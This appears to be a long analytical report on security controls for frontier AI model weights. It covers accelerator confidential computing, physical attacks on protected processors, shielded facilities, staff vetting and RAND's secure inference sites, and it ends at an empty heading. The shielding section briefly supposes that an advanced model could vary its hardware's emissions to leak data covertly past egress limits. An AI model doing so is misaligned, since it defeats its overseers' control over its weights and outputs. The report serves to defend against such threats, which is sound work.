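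Anthropic still listed egress limits among ten controls for protecting weights in 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the limits are. The company also says its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of attacks, which are the attackers the SL5 draft is written for.

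Anthropic has gone less far with air gaps. In 2025 it wrote that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026, after initial discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, though it had not focused on comparable physical security. It planned to put some inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date for moving training into them.

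## Security features required of AI chips

A limit on outgoing data slows the removal of weights from an enclave, but an intruder may still be able to read and copy them inside it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators that protect a covered model even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables between chips or gets hold of the hardware. In their March 2026 draft, they noted that the accelerators on sale did not yet provide all of these protections.

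### Why encrypted weights become readable

A company can keep weights encrypted while storing them on a drive or sending them over a cable, but an accelerator needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply them. Mathematical methods exist for calculating with encrypted data, but *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) judged them too slow for most practical AI work. A readable copy of the weights therefore stays in the accelerator's memory for as long as a job runs.

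In an ordinary server, the host can access the accelerator's memory. The host's driver, the software that operates the accelerator, loads the weights, lists the calculations to run and collects the results. Engineers can also use debugging tools to inspect the memory or save a snapshot of it. An intruder with full control of the host can do all of this.

Conventional standards secure the host, for example by restricting administrators and checking startup software. NIST SP 800-53 has controls that could cover accelerators, but it leaves that choice to each organization. Control SC-49, for example, requires hardware to separate whichever "security domains" the organization names. Another control covers protected storage for cryptographic keys, and NIST's example is a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that usually belongs to the host. A company could apply both controls to its servers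 without considering the accelerators inside them.

The SL5 draft fills in these blanks by applying the controls to accelerators in Weight Enclaves and defining the accelerator and its host as separate domains, so that an attacker who takes over the host doesn't automatically get the model.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report from May, describes how confidential computing can protect AI workloads in the cloud. It does not add controls to any baseline.

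### From encrypted input to encrypted output

Under the SL5 draft, data would pass through an accelerator in this order:

1. The sender checks the accelerator's identity and firmware, then encrypts the data so that only this accelerator can read it.
2. The host copies the encrypted data into the accelerator's memory.
3. The accelerator shuts the host out of that part of its memory.
4. The accelerator decrypts the data and calculates with it.
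5. The accelerator encrypts the result.
6. The accelerator lets the host back in to collect the encrypted result.

The accelerator must block the host's access before decrypting the weights and restore it only after encrypting the whole result. Otherwise, a compromised host could copy the decrypted weights or read any part of the result not yet encrypted.

In the Ascend-CC design, the accelerator decrypts the model once and blocks the host from accessing it until the session ends, so the weights don't need to be sent again for every request. Only the users' inputs and the model's answers pass in and out each time.

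A compromised host can still cut the power or withhold data. The path protects confidentiality and much of integrity, but not availability, which requires other defenses.

### What each feature stops

The path depends on several features that designers have to build into the chip. The most basic is the **root of trust**, a small part of the chip that attackers can't change and that is used to verify the rest. It contains an identity key that the manufacturer burns into the chip and the host can never read, so an attacker can't pass off a software imitation or a different chip as the real accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to have a separate protected store for the keys that encrypt data.

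In **attestation**, the accelerator records which firmware it loads at startup and signs the record with its identity key. A remote computer checks the signature and compares the record with the approved versions. A model's owner can withhold the decryption key until this check succeeds, as Nvidia recommends for models running on customers' own machines. Attestation stops a host from tricking the owner into sending weights to an accelerator with altered or outdated firmware, but it can't show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. The draft also requires accelerators to check one another this way before they exchange data, without relying on their hosts.

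**Memory isolation** prevents the host from accessing the accelerator's memory, including through direct memory access. Under the draft, the accelerator controls the setting, so even an administrator with full rights on the host can't turn it off. This stops an intruder on the host from copying the weights out of the accelerator, which is the simplest way to steal them.

**Interconnect encryption** protects the links between accelerators against tapping. Memory isolation does not help there because the data has already left the chip.

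**Signed code** means the accelerator runs only software with a valid cryptographic signature. The manufacturer must sign the firmware, which carries out the other protections, because an attacker who could replace the firmware could switch those protections off. The draft extends the rule to operators, the small programs that each perform one step of a model's work, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

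Signing operators individually doesn't prevent what the draft calls a composition attack. Copying data and returning a result are both legitimate operations, but a compromised host could combine approved operations like these to copy part of the weights into a result. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that the firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the company could merge many operations into larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data. Merging doesn't need the chip maker's help but makes the company's software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings, where the sequence of operations probably changes often.

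**Tamper protection** detects attempts by someone with physical access to the chip to open or probe it, and may respond by erasing secrets. Ordinary security chips protect their keys this way, but the draft calls for the same protection wherever an accelerator holds readable data, including its memory and compute cores. It also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because someone who alters the chip at those stages could add a backdoor that bypasses every other security feature.

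Companies would have to write these features into their purchase contracts and ask for them years before the chips exist. They would also test a sample of the delivered accelerators by trying to read protected memory from the host, checking that attestation works, and trying to load unsigned firmware. A chip with a well-hidden backdoor could pass all three tests, so the draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, using methods such as X-rays, though this too might miss a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors.

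### What Nvidia sells

Confidential computing began with ordinary processors (CPUs). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that early versions protected calculations inside the CPU and encrypted the server's main memory. Nvidia extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and then with Blackwell.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes several of the features in the SL5 draft. Each GPU has a key fused into it, runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, and can attest to its state. In confidential mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU, turns off a hardware debugging port, and prevents the server's management controller from accessing customers' data. This last restriction should limit the damage from the controller flaws that Nvidia's researchers found.

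Nvidia's system differs most from the SL5 draft in the role of the CPU. As the draft notes, Blackwell's isolation depends on the CPU, which must have its own protected area, created with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The customer's software and the GPU driver run there in a confidential virtual machine, which the server's operator can't read, and the driver agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. This shuts out the server's main operating system and its administrators. But the system still has to trust the CPU and everything inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks into the protected area can use the GPU as its owner would.

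Nvidia's confidential mode addresses some physical attacks, so the draft's other criticism, that commercial products exclude them, is too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but not "sophisticated" ones. This makes little difference to a company worried about attacks by states, since a state can carry out sophisticated attacks.

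Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, closes some of the gaps. Its NVL72 rack forms what Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls a unified security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, whereas Blackwell's encrypted links cover at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. According to Nvidia, the new rack encrypts the links between GPUs, between CPUs, and between GPUs and CPUs. Customers can verify its CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers together without an outside connection. An SL5 enclave would need that option because it could not contact Nvidia's online attestation service. Nvidia states on its product page that the platform's chips are already in full production.

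The CPU is still one of the trusted parts in the new rack. Nvidia's new CPU, Vera, has confidential computing built in and is in the same domain as the GPUs. This is a clear improvement on Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, for which the company lists no confidential computing. But the SL5 draft takes the opposite approach and assumes that the host is hostile. A domain that covers a whole rack also has more components in which a single flaw could expose the model.

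Outsiders have trouble judging how well these security features work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of Nvidia's GPU protections, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers tested whether data stayed protected on different routes between the CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to Nvidia. A company that buys these chips has to trust much of Nvidia's account of them, and passing the draft's acceptance tests would do little to change that.

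### A design that trusts only the accelerator

The SL5 draft cites Ascend-CC as a promising alternative. To build it, Dhar and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei's Zurich research center changed the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator so that the accelerator needs no trusted CPU. They assume that the attacker controls the whole host, including its operating system, driver and AI software.

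The accelerator follows nearly the same steps as in the SL5 draft. When the host commands it to run a model, the accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model and data. It starts decrypting only after its memory manager confirms that the access is gone, and it stops the job if the removal fails. After the run, it encrypts the answer with a key it shares only with the user. It then gives the host access to that part of its memory, where the host can read only encrypted data.

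The design also guards against composition attacks, in which the host adds, removes or reorders a model's operators. The model's owner creates a cryptographic code for the exact sequence of operators. Before running a job, the accelerator recalculates the code from the operators the host has supplied, and it refuses to run the job if the codes do not match. Developers can keep using PyTorch without rewriting their programs.

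This is good evidence that an accelerator can exclude the host, at least for a small model on one chip. The tests covered only inference, with models of up to 13 billion weights on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. A fixed sequence of operators suits inference better than research, where people keep changing the code.

Linking many of these accelerators would be harder. The prototype encrypts data on general-purpose cores inside the accelerator, at no more than 6.1 gigabytes per second. A Blackwell GPU can exchange up to 1,800 gigabytes per second with other GPUs, so a large cluster built on this design would need dedicated encryption hardware on every link.

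The researchers also left out of scope side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through timing or power use. They argue that an attacker with physical access to the accelerator gains nothing because all data enters and leaves encrypted. That would not satisfy the SL5 draft, which also requires protection against someone who opens the chip while it holds readable weights.

### What protection costs in speed

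The measured slowdown from confidential computing ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 times, depending on the hardware, software and job. The highest figures come from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), which tested training on four GPUs. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for a protected area. In the table, the B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two authors at Confidential.ai. The B300 figures come from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, and the Ascend figures come from Dhar and colleagues.

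| Hardware | Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Nvidia GPUs | Training, average of several tests | 8.7 times slower |
| 4 Nvidia GPUs | Training GPT-2-XL, a small older model | 41.6 times slower; 3.0 times after tuning |
| 8 B200 GPUs | Training models with about 40 billion weights | 10–13% slower |
| 1 B200 GPU, standard software | Running Qwen3-8B | 34–39% lower output |
| 1 B200 GPU, modified software | Running Qwen2.5-72B at various lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
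| 4 B200 GPUs, modified software | Running MiniMax-M2.7, with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% lower output |
| 8 B200 GPUs, modified software | Running the same model | About 3% lower output |
| B300 GPUs | Running Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% lower output |
| 1 Ascend 910A | Running Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights | Generally under 0.1% slower |

Calculations take about as long in confidential mode as without it, but communication causes delays. On a B200, each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. A program that sends hundreds of small instructions for every token therefore slows down badly unless it bundles them. In a test that imitated a running language model, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

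In confidential mode, standard software also loses time because it can no longer copy each token out of the GPU while the GPU starts on the next one. Modified software restores this overlap, which explains most of the difference between the two single-GPU results in the table. A company that switches on confidential mode without changing its software may therefore conclude that the mode reduces its capacity by a third, when better software would remove nearly all of the loss.

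When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Longer answers spread this overhead over more tokens. On eight B200s, protection reduced output by about 14% when answers were 256 tokens long, but by a few percent at best when they were 2,048 tokens long.

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table shows that level in only 2 of the 14 settings it tested. The average loss was 3.9%. These losses are still small for a company whose weights every administrator could otherwise read.

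The overhead for training is harder to estimate. In the 2025 tests, every exchange of gradients between protected chips required encryption and checking at both ends, and this work grew with the number of GPUs. Sending gradients in fewer, larger batches helped a lot, but GPT-2-XL still trained three times slower. The much lower overhead on B200s is probably due mainly to Blackwell's built-in link encryption. But the B200 study used only eight GPUs in one server, a very small training cluster, and did not measure the traffic between servers that a frontier training run depends on. Its figure of 10 to 13% is therefore not a reliable estimate for such a run.

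Loading a model is also slower in confidential mode. In one test, data moved from the host to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second with the mode on and 51.6 with it off. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds instead of two. The delay would hardly affect a server that keeps one model in memory for weeks, but it would slow one that often swaps models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same problem with swapping on H100s. Training jobs would probably also take longer to save checkpoints, since those leave the GPU by the same route.

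Confidential mode has drawbacks that do not appear in benchmarks. It turns off the detailed timing and profiling tools that engineers use to find slow code, because an attacker could use the same measurements to infer what the GPU is doing. Nvidia offers a development mode that turns profiling back on. Some programming features don't work in confidential mode, according to Nvidia's operations guide, so a company may have to rewrite part of its software.

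### Physical attacks on protected processors

Nvidia's stated goals include preventing a device attached to a server's memory from leaking data. For the host's main memory, this depends on encryption in Intel's or AMD's processors. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated this encryption on recent servers with either company's processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered secret keys from the protected areas, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With the attestation keys, they could make an unprotected machine pass the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. Weeks earlier, a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium had broken similar protections on older servers with a device that cost about $50.

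Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia replied that physical security at the site reduces the risk.

These results strengthen the case for two of the SL5 requirements. If the accelerator did not depend on the CPU, stealing the CPU's attestation key would no longer be enough to impersonate a protected system. Tamper protection would make it harder to attack the accelerator in the same way. Until such chips are on sale, a company has to keep attackers away from its servers, as the vendors suggest. That is easier in a guarded building of its own than in a rented one, but the people who build, deliver and maintain the machines still handle them.

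## Buildings, electromagnetic leakage and staff vetting

Keeping attackers away from the machines takes secure buildings and trustworthy staff. Commercial data centers, US intelligence facilities and the SL5 draft have very different rules for both.

### Three kinds of secure building

A commercial data center usually has a fence, guards, cameras and doors that open with a badge or a fingerprint. The operator typically runs a commercial background check on its own employees, while repair firms and customers' technicians enter under the operator's visitor rules. The growth of AI has not yet brought more protection against espionage into the main building standard, TIA-942-C. ISE Magazine's *TIA Announces Initiatives to Support AI-Driven Data Center Infrastructure* lists dense cabling, more bandwidth, power and cooling as the subjects of a planned AI addendum.

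The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which range from single rooms to whole buildings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for them in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, and in supporting standards. A SCIF has to resist people who try to break in, listen through the walls or pick up signals from the equipment. A government official must accredit it before anyone can use it for this intelligence.

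Thiergart and colleagues apply part of ICD 705 to "Red Zones", which contain all the hardware of the SL5 Network and every place where people use it. Areas with no network path to protected information are "Black Zones", and they can be in the same building. How much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether a company is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, models that act on their own, and theft of algorithms. The draft does not assign particular rules to each case, so two companies could both cite ICD 705 and build quite different Red Zones.

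| | Commercial data center | SCIF | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and windows | The owner decides, sometimes to earn a TIA-942 rating | Continuous, soundproofed enclosure with few or no windows | Same enclosure; windows only where safety codes require them |
| Alarm response | The owner decides | 5 or 15 minutes | 5 or 15 minutes |
| Electromagnetic leakage | Rarely covered | A government specialist decides what each site needs | Shielding for every Red Zone, plus shielded racks in Weight Enclaves |
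| Cables leaving the secure area | Encryption, at the owner's choice | Hardened conduit for unencrypted traffic | Hardened conduit for all enclave traffic, even if encrypted |
| Entry | Badge holders, often alone | Cleared staff who need access | Two people with the company's highest vetting level |
| Staff checks | Commercial background check | Government investigation | The company's own five-level scheme |
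| Approval of the site | The owner, sometimes with an auditor | Government official | The company's security chief or site security manager |

### Walls, doors and alarms

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier. Many ordinary data halls have raised floors and suspended ceilings, and an intruder may be able to crawl under or over a wall that stops at either. Openings for air ducts, power and fire suppression must not leave gaps in the barrier.

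The barrier must also meet Sound Group 3 or 4, two government grades of soundproofing. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Soundproofing probably matters more in a company's research offices than in its machine halls, where the cooling equipment drowns out most conversation.

An intruder should have to pass several layers of security, such as a fence and a guarded entrance, before reaching the Red Zone. Every entrance and exit of the zone has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The mantrap requires more than one form of identification and has sensors that detect anyone who tries to follow an authorized person through. Alarms cover the zone's entrances, and motion detectors cover its interior.

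ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers before leaving the room unoccupied. The limit is five minutes for open storage, where material stays accessible outside such containers. The SL5 draft repeats both limits without stating which applies to a rack of accelerators. A cluster can't run inside a locked container, so a machine hall seems to count as open storage, and a large campus would probably need its own guards to reach every hall within five minutes.

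An intruder can pull a drive out of a server in five minutes, so a five-minute response protects the weights only if the outer layers delay the intruder for longer than that, or if the drive is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere.

### TEMPEST and shielded racks

Electronic circuits give off weak radio signals as their currents change, and some of these changes also travel back along the power cable. A spy with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. The US government calls its rules against this leakage TEMPEST. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on it outside classified settings.

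In every Red Zone, the SL5 draft requires shielding that keeps radio signals inside and dedicated equipment that smooths the power supply to stop information leaking through the power line. Builders should include these measures in the original construction as far as practicable. The draft also bans wireless devices in Red Zones.

Weight Enclaves need a further layer. Racks that process covered models must have shielded enclosures that meet NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification. The draft gives the required reduction as 100 decibels (dB) for signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Decibels are logarithmic:

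reduction in dB = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(power inside ÷ power outside)

Each 10 dB of attenuation divides a signal's power by ten, so 100 dB divides it by ten billion. A one-watt signal inside the rack would be a tenth of a billionth of a watt outside.

Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for shielding the racks. States can extract sensitive information from emissions, and an advanced model might be able to vary its hardware's emissions to send a covert message. Such a message would bypass the enclave's limit on outgoing data, which applies only to the network connection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* deals with a similar problem for inspectors who want to verify what a data center is computing. Even if the inspectors tapped every optical fiber leaving a cluster, the owner might smuggle data around the taps.

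The danger of such a channel depends heavily on its speed. At one bit per second, a typical 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, but a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years. At a million bits per second, the model would take about 93 days. Shielding therefore mainly protects keys and other short secrets, unless an attacker can build a fast channel. The draft cites no measurements of how much information real accelerators leak.

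### Whether a whole campus needs full shielding

A cluster of 200,000 accelerators with 72 in each rack has almost 2,800 racks. If the cluster trains a covered model, the draft requires a shielded enclosure for each rack. Each enclosure needs openings for power, cooling and network fibers. At 10 gigahertz a radio wave is three centimeters long, so even small gaps need careful treatment. Opening the door for a repair also breaches the shielding.

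The task force has not decided whether racks need the full 100 dB or could meet a reduced specification. It also has not decided which TEMPEST zone Red Zones belong to. TEMPEST zones generally reflect how close an eavesdropper could get.

Distance is a good reason to reduce the shielding specification on a remote campus. In open space, a radio signal loses 20 dB each time the distance increases tenfold, so the signal is 40 dB weaker at a fence one kilometer away than at one 10 meters away. The building's shielding also helps, because the decibels of successive layers roughly add. If the building provided 60 dB, racks with 40 dB would bring the total to about 100 dB before counting distance. A research office on a city street would have less scope to reduce the specification this way, although it would also have far less equipment to shield.

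Only a rack's enclosure would weaken the emissions reaching a receiver hidden inside the hall, since distance and the building's shielding don't help there. This is the best reason to keep a strict specification for racks. But someone would still have to get the receiver past the mantrap and later retrieve it, or connect it to something that leads outside. Without measurements, requiring 100 dB of shielding for every rack looks hard to justify on a site that already has a shielded building and a distant fence. A company could test a few racks before ordering thousands, but it would need to do so early, while the building's design could still change.

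The task force has started work on a more specific set of rules. The NIST (2026) program for a July 2026 workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the SL5 draft's six authors, on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705. The talk's title mentions secure work areas and protection against emanations at frontier AI data centers. The March draft and the matching page of the June web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, had mentioned such an overlay only as something SL5 might need.

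### Five sensitivity levels

The draft requires a company to assign every position one of five sensitivity levels and to review the assignments at least once a year. The level depends on how much access the job gives to covered models and critical infrastructure, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. People at outside companies who develop hardware for the site also get levels.

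| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment that the company monitors them |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also report travel and acknowledge the rules on two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving the company |

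Under the March draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire for US security clearances, covering past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. For SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

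Monitoring also increases with the level. At the two lowest levels, the company periodically checks for criminal records and audits accounts. At SenL-5, it closely monitors what people do on the restricted systems. A team of security, legal and human resources staff can suspend someone's access if warning signs appear.

A rule called two-person integrity requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, so even SenL-5 staff may not be alone there. A SenL-5 employee must also continuously escort everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians. Like dual authorization, two-person integrity partly makes up for the weakness of private vetting.

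Read literally, these rules would require a researcher using the SL5 Network in the San Francisco office to have either the vetting meant for weight custodians or an escort all day, because every place where people use the network is in a Red Zone. The company would have to give its highest level of vetting to far more people than handle weights. A later version may be narrower. *Personnel Screening*, from the SL5 Task Force's June web edition, sets vetting requirements for people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which are much smaller than Red Zones.

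### Why a company cannot issue a government clearance

A company can copy the questions on the SF-86, but it lacks the government's means of checking the answers. Government investigators can search law enforcement and intelligence records that are closed to private employers, and lying to the investigators is a federal crime. Some agencies also use polygraph tests, which federal law bars most private employers from requiring. The government may also know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a particular person, but the company would learn this only if an agency told it.

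The June text of the screening control no longer mentions the Private SF-86. It describes vetting at the highest levels as "an active area of research" and offers two options. In the first, the government uses its existing powers to investigate the company's staff and decide whom to approve. The SL5 Task Force considers this the strongest option, though it might need new legal authority. In the second, the company runs the five-level scheme itself, ideally with information from the government.

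State privacy law complicates the company-run route. The task force lists as an open question whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in what it calls "high-restriction states", and names three laws:

- The **California Privacy Rights Act** gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds, including rights to see it and, with exceptions, to have it deleted.
- California's **Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act** regulates background reports on a person's character and reputation. An employer generally has to notify the employee and get written permission.
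- The **Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act** requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue over violations. A mantrap that recognizes faces or fingerprints would fall under it.

None of these laws prohibits vetting, and a company can make consent a condition of access to the most sensitive areas. But the laws let employees see more of the process than a security team might like, and mistakes can be expensive. California, where many AI companies are based, also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The draft does not specify its restrictions on former SenL-5 staff, but a ban on joining a rival would probably be unenforceable there.

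Foreign staff are harder to vet. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens and for offices abroad as unresolved. A company may be unable to verify someone's history in a country whose authorities won't cooperate or whose records it can't trust. It also can't simply exclude foreigners, because US employment law restricts discrimination by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship.

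Government vetting may not solve this problem, because US clearances normally go only to citizens and Thiergart has noted that many technical staff at AI companies are not citizens. A company that relied on it could lose some of the researchers it most needs. If the company kept them and did its own vetting, their backgrounds would be the hardest to check.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

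In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around September 30 in a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

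Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes further allegations. On October 5 the engineer allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

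According to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge later allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation was over. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

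The SL5 rules might not have applied to this room. They protect covered models and "secrets", and a company that cared only about theft of weights could leave its conference rooms outside the Red Zone. Prosecutors say meetings in this room often dealt with proprietary research and product plans, so a recorder there could capture algorithmic insights.

If the company had made the room a Red Zone, the mantrap would have been the most useful measure, because it would have kept an engineer without authorization from going in alone to install or collect a device. Soundproof walls would not have stopped a microphone inside the room from recording. Radio shielding would have blocked a device's transmissions, but it would not have stopped a device that stored its recordings until somebody retrieved it.

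It is much less clear that vetting would have helped. A SenL-3 employee has to report foreign contacts, but an employee with family abroad may have many innocent ones. Closer monitoring might have flagged the searches for rooms and calendars, but employees look up meeting rooms every day. If the allegations are true, a reliable door lock and regular searches for hidden devices would have helped more than a longer vetting questionnaire, and would have cost a small fraction of what shielding does.

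OpenAI reported the device to the FBI, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. The company had not notified the authorities of its 2023 breach.

### When a company accredits its own building

Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits each Red Zone. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether this "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation, and the June web edition did not resolve the question.

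An official from outside the company accredits a SCIF, whereas a chief security officer approving an AI data center works for the company that wants to open it, and would have to delay a building worth billions of dollars if its walls or alarms fell short. RAND has noted that AI companies work under competitive pressure, and IAPS expects them to underinvest in security. The security officer might resist that pressure, but a customer or a government would have no way to tell whether that had happened.

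Foreign states often breach high-security government systems, so government accreditation doesn't guarantee security either. But it brings in an official who has seen many other sites and may know about attacks that are still secret. Other agencies may accept that official's decision, whereas nobody outside the company has to accept a self-accreditation.

The value of self-accreditation depends on what the company is certifying. An outside laboratory can place a transmitter inside a rack and measure how much of the signal escapes, and an inspector can set off an alarm and time the guards' response. If the company published such results, it would matter less who signed the accreditation. Other decisions, such as which parts of ICD 705 apply, which rooms belong in the Red Zone and whether a custodian is trustworthy, depend on judgment. An outsider would find these hard to check even with full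 access to the site, and the draft leaves all of them to the company.

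## Securing sites that only run trained models

The rules on escorts, vetting and locked rooms are easier to follow at a site that only runs trained models, because few people need to go inside when nobody is writing training code or investigating failed experiments. The network boundary is hard to secure because requests and answers have to cross it all day.

### What changes after training

An inference server only reads the model's weights, whereas a training job rewrites them at every step. The server's operator can therefore record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and refuse to load any that don't match. This makes tampering much easier to detect than during training, when nobody knows in advance what the correct weights will be. The software can stay fixed too, so an inference site can follow the signed-code rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose for Weight Enclaves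 with little difficulty.

In other ways, the weights are more exposed than they are during training. According to *CloakLM* (2026), training happens on tightly controlled infrastructure, and the weights in memory keep changing as it runs. Once a model is in service, its weights stay in the accelerator's memory in large unbroken blocks, and the software reads them in a predictable order. An attacker who can read that memory therefore gets long, usable pieces of the model. *CloakLM* proposes scattering and shuffling the blocks, which would slow down a thief who didn't know the layout.

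Companies also tend to run a trained model at many sites, some of them rented. The Foundation for American Innovation left such sites out of its gap analysis, but warned that the security problem becomes "fractal" as it expands to include functions such as inference.

### RAND's secure inference data center

In August 2026, RAND proposed the strictest design, a purpose-built SL5 site called a secure inference data center. It would protect trained models and the data they process against the most advanced states. The proposal is a strategy for building such sites, and RAND recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping.

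The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions, or realms, and uses data diodes, the one-way links described earlier. Because the service must receive questions and return answers, it needs at least one diode in each direction. *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application for a different system, illustrates this arrangement, with data entering the more secure side through one diode and leaving through another. The secure side runs on a very small operating system core that has been mathematically proved correct.

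An ordinary two-way connection carries acknowledgments, error messages and requests to resend, and an attacker can hide data in these or use them to trigger a bug. If two diodes are used instead, one for each direction, neither link can return such messages. Each link can also be limited to one kind of message, such as a question of fixed maximum length, with a simple device to check that messages comply.

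RAND wants to formally verify the rules for passing messages between realms, meaning that engineers would prove mathematically that the rules do what their specification requires. A proof can cover every possible message, including those that nobody thought to test. It might show, for example, that no sequence of inputs can make the boundary device forward an answer over the size limit. It won't reveal errors in the specification itself or show that a factory altered the chip.

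Formal proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is a good reason to use minimal, purpose-built parts, as RAND insists. An ordinary server has remote management, spare ports and millions of lines of software that an inference site doesn't need. RAND's method covers the design from concept to circuit and reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. The accelerators and the model are far too complicated to verify easily, so the boundary would have to hold even if they misbehaved.

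*AI Security Priorities* applies a similar idea to a single device. Its proposed "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface for requests. The module still has to be developed, whereas RAND says its sites can be built today with proven technologies.

That claim is striking because RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The narrower task explains part of the change, since a site with fixed software and few users avoids many of the problems of a research network. Diodes and small verified components have a track record in other high-security systems, but a complete AI site that combines them has none. The accelerators on sale in 2026 also lacked some of the protections in the SL5 draft. The claim will be more convincing after a skilled team has attacked a prototype.

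RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A model at such a site couldn't freely browse the web or work through a customer's online accounts, as many AI agents now do. The operator couldn't simply download a fix for a software flaw, and repairs might have to wait until one of the few people allowed to touch the machines was available.

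RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. They suit national security well because its users are known and already accept restrictions. Emergency response is a less obvious fit because RAND's design aims at confidentiality and integrity. An emergency service also needs the model to keep working during a disaster, when repairs are hardest, so it would probably need a second site.

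### The monitored gateway

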